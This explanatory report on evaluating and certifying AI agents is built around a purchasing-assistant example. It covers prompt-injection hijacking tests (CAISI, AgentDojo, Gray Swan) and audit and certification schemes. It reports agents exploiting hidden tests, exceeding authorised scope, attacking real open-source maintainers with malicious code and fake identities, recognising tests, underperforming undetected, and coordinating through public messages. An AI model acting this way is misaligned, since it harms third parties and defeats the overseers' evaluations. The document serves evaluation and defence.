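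Keeping test data from developers also won't be enough for agents, because an agent, unlike a face recognition algorithm, can look for the answers itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions to METR included exploits designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. An agent testbed should therefore keep its answers and grading software on a separate system that the agent cannot reach, and give the agent no feedback from the grader until the run is over.

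## Testing whether an agent stays within its limits

Before the firm gives the printer assistant a company card, it wants to know how often the assistant will exceed its purchasing permission. The assistant might do so on its own or because someone planted an instruction in an email. A tester has to measure the rates of these two failures separately, and neither rate shows how much damage the assistant could do.

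### Ability, tendency and resistance

Testers measure an agent's ability to do harm by switching off its safeguards, telling it to do something harmful and seeing how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses hacking exercises. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks on average and completed a 32-step simulated intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* but solved none in the hardest tier. These results help defenders prepare, but the firm can't tell from them whether its assistant will overspend.

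Testing whether an agent tends to exceed its scope requires a different set-up. The agent gets an ordinary task, stated limits and an opportunity to break them, but nobody asks it to do so. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A test of resistance to hijacking adds an attacker, who writes text meant to divert the agent from its task.

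An agent can appear safe because it lacks the skill to carry out an attack. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of agents by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. When the user's request was harmless, both agents did better on safety in Farsi than in English, even if the material they read contained an attack. The Canadian team attributed this to the agents' difficulty following planted Farsi instructions and using the tools. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. A buyer who sees a low violation rate should therefore also check that the agent can do the job.

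### A procedure for the printer assistant

1. Fix the configuration. Record the exact model version, instructions, tools, memory and computing budget, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. In the joint exercise, a higher temperature lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's, although the report's analysis and its summary disagree about which model was which.
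2. Write the permitted scope before the first trial. If the limit is $200, state whether delivery counts towards it, and state what the assistant may do with each tool. In an AISI test in July, the instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet, as OpenAI notes in its account. Some agents used it against real people.
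3. Build realistic tasks in a copy of the firm's systems, with invented data and no route to a real supplier. Include temptations, such as the right cartridge at $205 or a password that the manager has left in a file. Ask a person to complete every task within the rules. In one task in the joint exercise, the instructions named a file `encrypt.txt` when it was really `encrypt.py`, and this mistake made 4 of 10 attempts fail.
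4. Add hostile inputs to copies of some tasks, in places where an outsider could put them, such as emails, product pages and reviews. Comparing the two versions shows which violations the attack caused.
5. Score actions as well as answers. Take the actions from the simulated supplier's order book and the mail server's log, because the agent's final message may leave them out. Count completed tasks too, or an agent that refuses everything will get a perfect score.
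6. Repeat every task from a clean start, so that nothing left over from one run affects the next.
7. Report the number of tasks, runs and violations, with a range of uncertainty and a separate result for each kind of violation.

### CAISI's hijacking experiments

Experiments published in January 2025 by NIST's AI centre, CAISI, show how much depends on the fourth step. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each trial, the agent receives a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attacker's instruction to do something else. The trial counts as a hijacking if the agent completes the attacker's task.

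AgentDojo's developers had found this model to be among the best at resisting such attacks, and the strongest attack in the framework succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI staff then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They tested the attacks on other office tasks that they had held back, to check that the attacks worked beyond the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker needs little knowledge of a firm's systems. An operator that tested only the published attacks would have measured about a seventh of the success rate that a determined attacker could achieve.

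CAISI also added more damaging goals for the attacker, including running a program from an untrusted address and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. Across five goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. Operators need the results for each goal more than this average, because the goals differed in both success rate and potential harm. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was both easy and very damaging, while stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often but would do far more harm than the email.

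The 57% came from one attempt at each attack. When CAISI tried each one 25 times, the average rose to 80%. The chance of at least one success grows with each attempt, as it does with repeated scans for an agent. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can send 25 emails for free.

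For an attack that works 57% of the time, the same formula gives almost 100%, but CAISI measured 80%. The formula probably overestimates because 57% is an average over very different cases. Some attacks work nearly every time on some tasks, while others almost never work, however often the attacker tries. An operator therefore can't calculate the risk of repeated attacks from the average success rate of single attempts, and has to measure it by repeating the attacks.

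### Hijacking results since then

The centre's newer results come from a public competition held by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and that they succeeded at least once against every model. Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply, so a tester who read only the replies would have missed the successful attacks.

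The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates probably understate the danger from a skilled attacker, because they include failed experiments and an attacker can reuse a text that works. In later tests, CAISI found that attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with little money could therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most resistant models. Operators can try attacks on a model of their choice with Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a free version of the framework.

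OpenAI reports much higher resistance for Astra, which withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content in an internal test, up from 96.23% (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% would still give an attacker an even chance of success within about 330 attempts. OpenAI also trained the model with the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the test, so a different kind might succeed more often. For jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to give harmful help, the system card uses a more informative measure. It counts a success only if the model withstands all *n* attempts, and shows how the score changes as *n* grows. Operators should ask for hijacking results in the same form.

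### Grading what an agent did

The joint exercise shows how hard it is to score actions. The institutes published the results in July 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The network changed its name and mandate that December, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, so documents about the exercise use two names for the network.

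One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Depending on the language, one agent passed about 33–57% of the tasks and the other 14–35%. An agent also failed if it refused a legitimate task and, in some cases, if it could not work the tools, so these rates reflect more than safety. They are also imprecise, because the institutes ran each combination of agent and language only once, and with 156 tasks a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

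Two other models graded the agents' actions, and human graders disagreed with them on 15–41% of the tasks, depending on the model and the language. The models were usually too lenient. For example, some passed agents that had started carrying out a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, which the human graders counted as partial compliance.

A grader like this can't measure rare violations because, as with detectors on the supplier's site, false alarms outnumber the real cases. If an agent breaks its rules in 1% of trials and the grader misjudges 15% of violating trials and 15% of compliant ones, it will flag about 16% of all trials, nearly all of them wrongly. For the printer assistant, ordinary software can do most of the grading by comparing the simulated order book with the written permission. People can then grade the cases that need judgement, such as whether a compatible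 cartridge from another maker was acceptable. Seah and colleagues also recommend keeping a record of the agent's reasoning, since it can reveal an unsafe approach that happened to end harmlessly.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the printer assistant completes 300 trials without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is still 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test can't rule out a rate near 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a provider whose assistants carry out 10,000 tasks a day could have 100 violations a day.

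After *n* clean trials, the upper limit on the violation rate is approximately 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials, and the provider could still have one violation a day. A single violation in those 30,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. The tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further violations, to bring the limit back down to 1 in 10,000.

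The 0% violation rate OpenAI reported for Astra also has to be interpreted in light of the number of trials. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would be about 3% after 100 trials with no violations, and about 0.06% after 5,000. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI amended it to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor way to reach 300 runs. If the tester ran 20 tasks 15 times each and saw no violation, up to 14% of the firm's tasks could still be of a kind that always causes one, because 20 tasks are a small sample. Some repetition is still necessary, because a model can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. In the other half of the joint exercise, two models attempted hacking tasks ten times each. On one of the two benchmarks, one model had mixed results on 49%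 of the tasks and the other on 57%. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so after about five runs of each task, a tester will probably learn more by adding new tasks.

At two minutes each, 30,000 trials would take 1,000 hours, or ten hours on 100 copies of the test environment. That is practical if software scores the runs, but not if a person has to read every one. The firm can get by with fewer trials if it tests its controls separately. If a policy check outside the model is supposed to block every order above $200, the tester can send it a few hundred awkward orders directly and save the long test for mistakes the check can't catch, such as ordering cartridges that don't fit the printer.

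### Scope violations at the UK institute

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

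Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) contained such actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 10–36% for Mythos 5 and 0–15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting actions instead of runs would be misleading, because a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long sequence.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 3% here is far below the 48% in OpenAI's own test. The tests used different tasks, offered different opportunities for violations and counted different things as violations, so neither figure is the model's general violation rate. The same is true of Astra's 0%. As Socket points out, OpenAI's system card also describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Testers should count attempted attacks as well as completed ones, because the number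 completed also depends on the model's skill.

For the July exercise, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its scope. These faults explain much of the behaviour, but AISI found that in some other runs the agent went outside the scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

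### From the test to the firm's own systems

A test result applies to the configuration the laboratory tested, and a new version can behave very differently under the same product name. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, resisted older hijacking attacks much better than the previous version did. New tools matter as much. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The firm should rerun a fixed set of tasks whenever the model, instructions or tools change, and add new attacks regularly even when nothing has changed. A certificate based on a test should name the configuration it covers.

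Testing one agent at a time also misses how agents affect each other. During the AISI exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so the intervals above are probably too narrow. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address, and they list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in current methods. The firm can at least test the assistant together with its ordering agent and a simulated sales agent that sometimes misstates prices, though these tests can't include every agent the assistant will meet.

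Artificial test environments can distort results too. In the joint exercise, a simulated search tool rejected commands that the real one accepts, so agents failed for reasons that would not arise in real use. Some agents also copied a planted instruction as if it were ordinary text. More realistic attacks might have worked better, in which case the test made the agents look safer than they were. But fully realistic tests can be dangerous, as AISI discovered. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations, having restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. Purchasing is easier to simulate safely than hacking, because a copy of the supplier's site can accept orders without shipping anything.

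The hardest problem is that models sometimes recognise a test, which can bias the result in either direction. An agent may break rules more readily if it reasons that the consequences aren't real. In the joint exercise, one agent invented an identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and added a reminder to use "such simulations responsibly". In the English tasks alone, the institutes found at least two cases of test awareness in one agent and five in the other.

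Models also misjudge whether the systems they act on are real. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) compares the three models that broke into real organisations during Anthropic's tests. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached live systems and continued. Mythos 5, in the PyPI case, reverted to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal prototype, stopped once it concluded that the target was real, though Anthropic would have wanted it to stop sooner. In its own incident, AISI has not been able to establish when the agent treated its actions as real in its reasoning.

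The opposite bias is worse for a buyer, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI found cases where Astra's reasoning discussed how it would be graded or monitored, and in some of them Astra acted on this in a way that would undermine the evaluation. Astra could also underperform without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. It is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so searching that reasoning for mentions of a test will miss some cases.

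One remedy is to test agents on real tasks, which should be harder to tell from ordinary use than invented ones. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI still lists recognition of tests among the limits of its results. The firm could do the same on a small scale by replaying last month's purchase requests in its copy of the systems, with personal details removed.

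The firm should also compare the test result with the assistant's record after deployment. Suppose the assistant completed 300 trials without a violation, which put the upper limit on its violation rate at about 1%, and then handles 2,000 tasks in its first few months. The firm checks the supplier's order records against the permissions it issued. A true rate of 1% would produce about 20 violations, and chance could raise that to about 28. If the firm finds 45, the test did not represent the assistant's actual work, and the firm should add those cases to the test and find out what they have in common. If it finds none, it should add a few forbidden orders to the records to test whether the check catches them.

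## Judging and certifying conformity

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Its value depends on who does the checking, what they examine and how soon what they examined changes. For example, a firm may tell its supplier that its printer assistant passed every test, but the supplier did not see the tests, and the firm has a reason to report a pass because it wants its orders accepted.

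### Who does the checking

In a self-declaration, the maker or operator compares its own agent with the standard and signs a statement of the result. This is cheap, and the maker can repeat it after every update, but the signatory benefits from a favourable result. The US Department of Defense long relied on contractors to attest that they followed NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the rules, and the department has since begun to phase in outside assessments.

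In a second-party check, a customer or other business partner carries out the assessment. For example, a supplier could send a purchasing assistant misleading price offers and see what it orders. The supplier has good reason to be strict but may lack the skill, and an assistant's maker with a thousand business partners can't host an audit by each of them. Independent certification replaces these audits with one assessment by a body that has no stake in the sale.

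Certification depends on four kinds of organisation. A standards body writes the requirements and the test method, a laboratory runs the tests, and a certifier reviews the results and issues the certificate. An accreditor checks that the laboratories and certifiers are competent, using ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers.

Standards writers, laboratories, certifiers and accreditors can each make mistakes that the next one doesn't catch. An agent that places 400 small orders can conform to a standard that caps the price of each order but not the total. A laboratory can configure the agent differently from other laboratories, or unknowingly test a version that the maker prepared for the test. A certifier can examine the wrong evidence. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, visited the French breast-implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 to assess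 its quality system. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected the implants, some of which contained industrial silicone. Accreditors observe only a sample of a certifier's work and get part of their income from fees paid by the bodies they accredit. Some certifiers have no accreditation at all, so a buyer should check that the certifier is in the accreditor's public register.

### Certifying a protocol, an organisation or an agent

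Conformance suites test whether software follows a protocol. The open-source suite for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, can act as an agent: it connects to a tool server, agrees on a protocol version, asks for the list of tools, calls one and checks the form of the reply. The MCP project also uses the pass rate to rank its software development kits, with 100% required for the top tier and 80% for the next. The equivalent suite for A2A, the protocol for communication between agents, separates mandatory rules from optional features, and tests an optional feature if the agent's card lists it.

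Both suites are free and need no certifier, so a developer who publishes a pass is making a self-declaration. A pass is good evidence that two programs will interpret each other's messages correctly, but it is no evidence about behaviour. An order for 400 cartridges can be as well formed as an order for four, and a tool server could pass while its search tool secretly copied the mailbox to an outsider.

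ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, applies to an organisation. An auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation assesses its risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. The organisation must justify leaving out any of the standard's 38 controls. Help Net Security interprets the standard as requiring each agent to have an owner, a stated purpose, limited access and a planned end. An auditor could pick ten agents from network logs and ask for records of these details, which would also test whether the organisation's inventory of agents was complete.

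An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and covers only the activities the organisation put in scope. It shows that the organisation had a working process when the auditor visited, not that any agent obeys its limits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it. Its models still broke into real organisations during tests in 2026, and the company took months to notice some of the intrusions. The certificate wasn't necessarily wrong, since a management audit doesn't test how a model behaves. ISO and its national members sell the text of the standard, certifiers such as Schellman sell the audits, and consultants sell help preparing for them. A later standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what these certifiers need to know about AI.

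AIUC-1, a scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to certifying a particular agent. AIUC is a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. The scheme covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It combines an audit of controls with technical tests. The certificate lasts one year, and the holder must repeat the tests at least every three months.

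A pass provides some evidence of how an agent behaves, but only in the configuration and against the attacks tested. Joshi and colleagues point out that such standards specify what a company must control but deliberately not how. Their example, control B006, requires a company to prevent unauthorised actions by agents. One company might meet it with a policy check outside the model, and another mainly with filters and instructions to the model, which a planted message can defeat more easily. A buyer should therefore ask for the test report and check the number of trials, the number of violations and the attacks used. AIUC earns money when companies adopt its standard, and auditors earn money from assessing them. The insurance partly offsets this financial interest, because insurers lose money if certified agents cause expensive failures.

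### How FIPS 140 validation works

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys. NIST and its Canadian partner have validated modules since 1995. US agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, and NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected.

The vendor first defines the module's boundary and hires an accredited laboratory. NIST's server tests the algorithms by sending inputs for the module to encrypt and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. The laboratory then checks the rest of the module against the standard, including how it stores and erases keys, who can use which functions, and whether it stops working when a self-test fails. Hardware modules at higher security levels must also resist physical tampering. Government reviewers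 read the laboratory's report, ask questions and issue a certificate that names the exact version and the systems on which the laboratory tested it.

Certification can take a long time. The OpenSSL project released version 3.1.2 of its widely used encryption library in August 2023 and received a certificate for that version's module in March 2025, 19 months later. Support for the 3.1 series ended the same month. The 19 months include preparation and laboratory work as well as the wait for reviewers. The queue for review had grown so long that in 2024 NIST began issuing interim certificates, which require a shorter review and last two years instead of the usual five.

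When a vendor changes a module's software, the certificate no longer covers it. If the laboratory confirms that the change doesn't affect security, NIST updates the record. Under the previous edition of the standard, FIPS 140-2, a vendor that changed less than 30% of the security-relevant features could have the laboratory retest mainly those features, while a larger change required a full validation. Vendors can use a quicker procedure to fix a known vulnerability, but until it is complete, an agency has to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, responded in 2025 with a policy that gives cloud providers more freedom to run repaired versions.

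Validation does not guarantee that a module is secure. In October 2017, researchers disclosed that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated keys that attackers could break. The library was in products with FIPS 140-2 certificates and in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The tests did not cover this weakness.

OpenSSL limits the effect of slow validation by keeping its certified module small and separate. Users can run the old module inside a newer release, so most of the library can change without affecting the certificate. An agent's maker could do the same with the policy check that enforces a spending limit. The check is ordinary software with predictable outputs, so it suits this kind of validation much better than the model does.

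### When the model changes every month

If certification of the printer assistant took 19 months and its model changed monthly, the certificate would describe a model 19 versions old. Even a fast test leaves gaps. Suppose that a test takes *t* days, updates arrive every *u* days and the firm installs each one immediately. The share of time during which the firm runs a certified version is

1 − *t*/*u*, or zero if *t* is longer than *u*.

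If the provider updates an agent monthly, a ten-day test lets the firm run a tested version about two-thirds of the time, but a 45-day test ends after the next update has already arrived. The firm can avoid running untested versions by keeping the old version until the new one passes, but this also delays any security improvements. To do this, it needs a contract that requires the provider to give notice of each update and keep the old version available during the test. Where a provider offers both fixed versions and a general product name that always points to the latest one, the firm should use a fixed version.

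Changes need different amounts of retesting. A workable scheme for the assistant would be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a switch to a backup model | Repeat the full test of behaviour before use |
| New tool, wider permission or new source of outside text | Test the tasks and attacks that the change makes possible |
| Revised instructions | Rerun a fixed set of tasks, and the full test if the results change |
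| New version of the policy check | Test the check directly with forbidden orders |
| Control incident, or a new attack that works on similar agents | Suspend the certificate until a targeted test passes |
| New name or screen design | Update the record without a test |

The full test can be fast if software runs and scores it. At two minutes each, 300 trials take ten hours, though a test that short can't rule out rare violations. A certifier can't send people every month, but it could keep its own hidden tasks on a server and have the maker submit each new version, much as vendors submit encryption algorithms to NIST's server. People would then examine failures, unusual results and a random sample of passes.

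Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A certifier and an agent's maker could similarly agree beforehand which updates the maker may install and what tests each must pass. An update that replaces the whole model should not qualify without a test, even if the provider routinely releases a new model every month.

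Each part of the certificate should have its own expiry date. The result on behaviour should expire at the next model change or after three months, whichever comes first, so for this assistant it would last about a month. The three-month limit makes sense even if the model doesn't change, because CAISI found that new attacks can defeat an agent that resisted the old ones. Three months is a judgement, not a measured optimum, though it matches AIUC-1's testing interval. The result of the policy check could last a year if nobody changes the code, and the audit of the firm's management could keep its three-year cycle.

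The supplier also needs to know that the certificate describes the assistant now placing the order. Joshi and colleagues' prototype records a hash of the active rules with every decision. If a certificate listed the hash of the tested rules, an auditor could compare it with the recorded hashes and find any order the assistant placed under different rules.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

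FIPS 140 became important because federal agencies had to buy cryptographic products that met it. Other laws and contracts can also make a standard for agents binding, but most cover only the largest developers or a narrow group of systems.

| Route | Whom it covers | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Contractors, under the Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST would decide the details | Proposed; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
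| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself | Law since 2024; standards late |
| Illinois audits | Large developers | An outside auditor every year, under a 2025 bill | State audit rules still taking shape |
| California registry | AI auditors | The state would list them, under a 2025 bill | State audit rules still taking shape |
| Great American AI Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Licensed private verifiers | Introduced in June; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
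| White House accord | Companies that signed it | An external auditor or evaluator | Signed in September; voluntary |
| Insurance | Whoever wants cover | The insurer, or a certifier it accepts | On sale; not compulsory |

In the EU, presumption of conformity gives companies a reason to follow an accepted standard, since an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. Providers can assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An outside body is required mainly for biometric systems whose provider has not fully applied the accepted standards. That body's certificates can last four years, which is far too long for an agent that keeps changing. An assistant that buys printer cartridges would not normally be high-risk, so the firm and supplier would gain little from this route.

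The Illinois bill, HB 3506, would require a large developer to publish a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer had followed it. Such an audit can find breaches of the protocol, but a developer with a weak protocol can still pass. California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state before doing audits required by state law, and would let people report misconduct. Enrolment makes auditors easier to trace but, unlike accreditation, doesn't show that they can test an agent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described state requirements for independent audits as still slowly taking shape in November, so companies should check the latest text before relying on either bill.

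The Great American AI Act would go further than a registry by having NIST's AI centre license independent verification organisations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Large developers would have to retain one and give it sufficient access to company materials. The verifiers would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is adequate, then report to the centre. HB 3506 lacks the second check. The bill would also override state AI laws, which civil society and labour groups criticised, so passing it could remove the state audits while creating federal ones. The centre would receive $300 million over three years, but it would have to write licensing criteria for a field with few agreed methods.

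Sector regulators could act sooner, but US banking regulators have not done so. Joshi and colleagues note that the regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, while leaving each bank responsible for governing such systems.

Insurers can encourage certification by charging more for an uncertified agent or refusing to cover it. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. This pressure may sway a small firm more than a law about large developers would. But insurers base prices on past claims, and agents have a short claims history. Insurers also care about losses they would have to pay for, which may not include harm to a supplier or to a stranger whose data leaks.

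### What an assessor needs to see

The dispute over access has mostly been about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Outside evaluators have typically had little time and limited access to models and technical information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice.

METR published its own proposal on 14 October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three subjects on which the public needs more evidence:

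- Alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. An assessor would analyse the developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse.
- Control, meaning whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- Acceleration, meaning how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI inside the company.

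Investigating an incident would take more than a finished model and a set of test questions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that METR's approach calls for reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

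The next day, Anthropic announced terms that meet part of this. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators get less, including SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

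OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

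The rule on interviews could matter more than the number of documents an assessor can open. Employees know which records to ask for, but they may keep quiet if they expect the company to trace what they say back to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

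Redactions can also prevent readers from checking a report's conclusion. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence because competitors could use it. A standard could require a second, independent reviewer to read the unredacted report and publish an opinion on whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

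Auditors also need a standard to judge against, which access alone doesn't supply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Apollo is attempting to make such claims in its assessment. For example, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect reasoning behind such behaviour. These questions are clearer than a general promise of safety, but an auditor would still need a threshold, such as the share of planted cases that OpenAI's monitors must catch.

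For this reason, "evaluator" is usually more accurate than "auditor". An older forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

### Who pays and who chooses the assessor

Companies normally pay their own certifiers. This gives them influence over the certifier, but the arrangement can work if the certifier doesn't depend on one client or sell it other services. Certifiers of management systems, for example, cannot also consult for the clients they certify. AI evaluation doesn't yet have an equivalent rule that everyone accepts. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly fund Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would not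 meet that condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

METR takes no payment for its assessments and, according to its website, can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use free tokens (computing credit for running the models) that the companies supply. Philanthropy provides much of its budget, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. This makes METR financially independent of the developers, but it still needs their permission for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a buyer choosing between two models would have wanted. It also calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

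This dependence would decrease if governments appointed assessors, or if all developers paid into a fund that a separate body spent. Either arrangement would need rules on conflicts of interest. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one existing standard, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to it.

The supplier can ask for much less than METR does. An assessor of the printer assistant needs the exact configuration, the written permission, a copy of the firm's systems to test in, and the suppliers' own order records to compare with the firm's log, but not the model's training records. The assessor should choose the test cases, because a firm that chooses them can leave out the orders its assistant gets wrong. The contract should let the assessor report a failed test to the supplier and prevent the firm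 from hiring a second assessor without disclosing the first one's findings.

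## How long usable standards take

An assessor of the printer assistant needs a standard to judge it against, and a promise to deliver one by a certain date can mean four things. Initial guidance is advice that an operator can start to use, such as NIST's ten tenets. A stable specification fixes requirements or message formats, so companies can build products without expecting the text to change soon. A validated test method is one that several laboratories have tried on the same item with acceptably close results. Working certification also needs accredited laboratories, certifiers and a way to handle updates.

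These dates can be years apart, and they don't always come in this order. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 but did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, the requirements for its certifiers, until July 2025. Certifiers were already issuing certificates by then, including one to Anthropic six months earlier. The IETF standardized the message for revoking a token in 2013, but operators still have no widely accepted method for measuring how long an agent keeps acting afterwards.

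### Typical durations

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Its rules offer tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, counted from the approval of the project, and much of that time is spent waiting for comments, translations and votes. Committee members usually have at least eight weeks to comment on an early draft. National bodies then have eight weeks to translate the next draft and twelve to vote on it, and a final vote takes another eight. These periods add up to 36 weeks, or about eight months, not counting time spent resolving disagreements. Committees can skip some of these steps if a draft meets little opposition.

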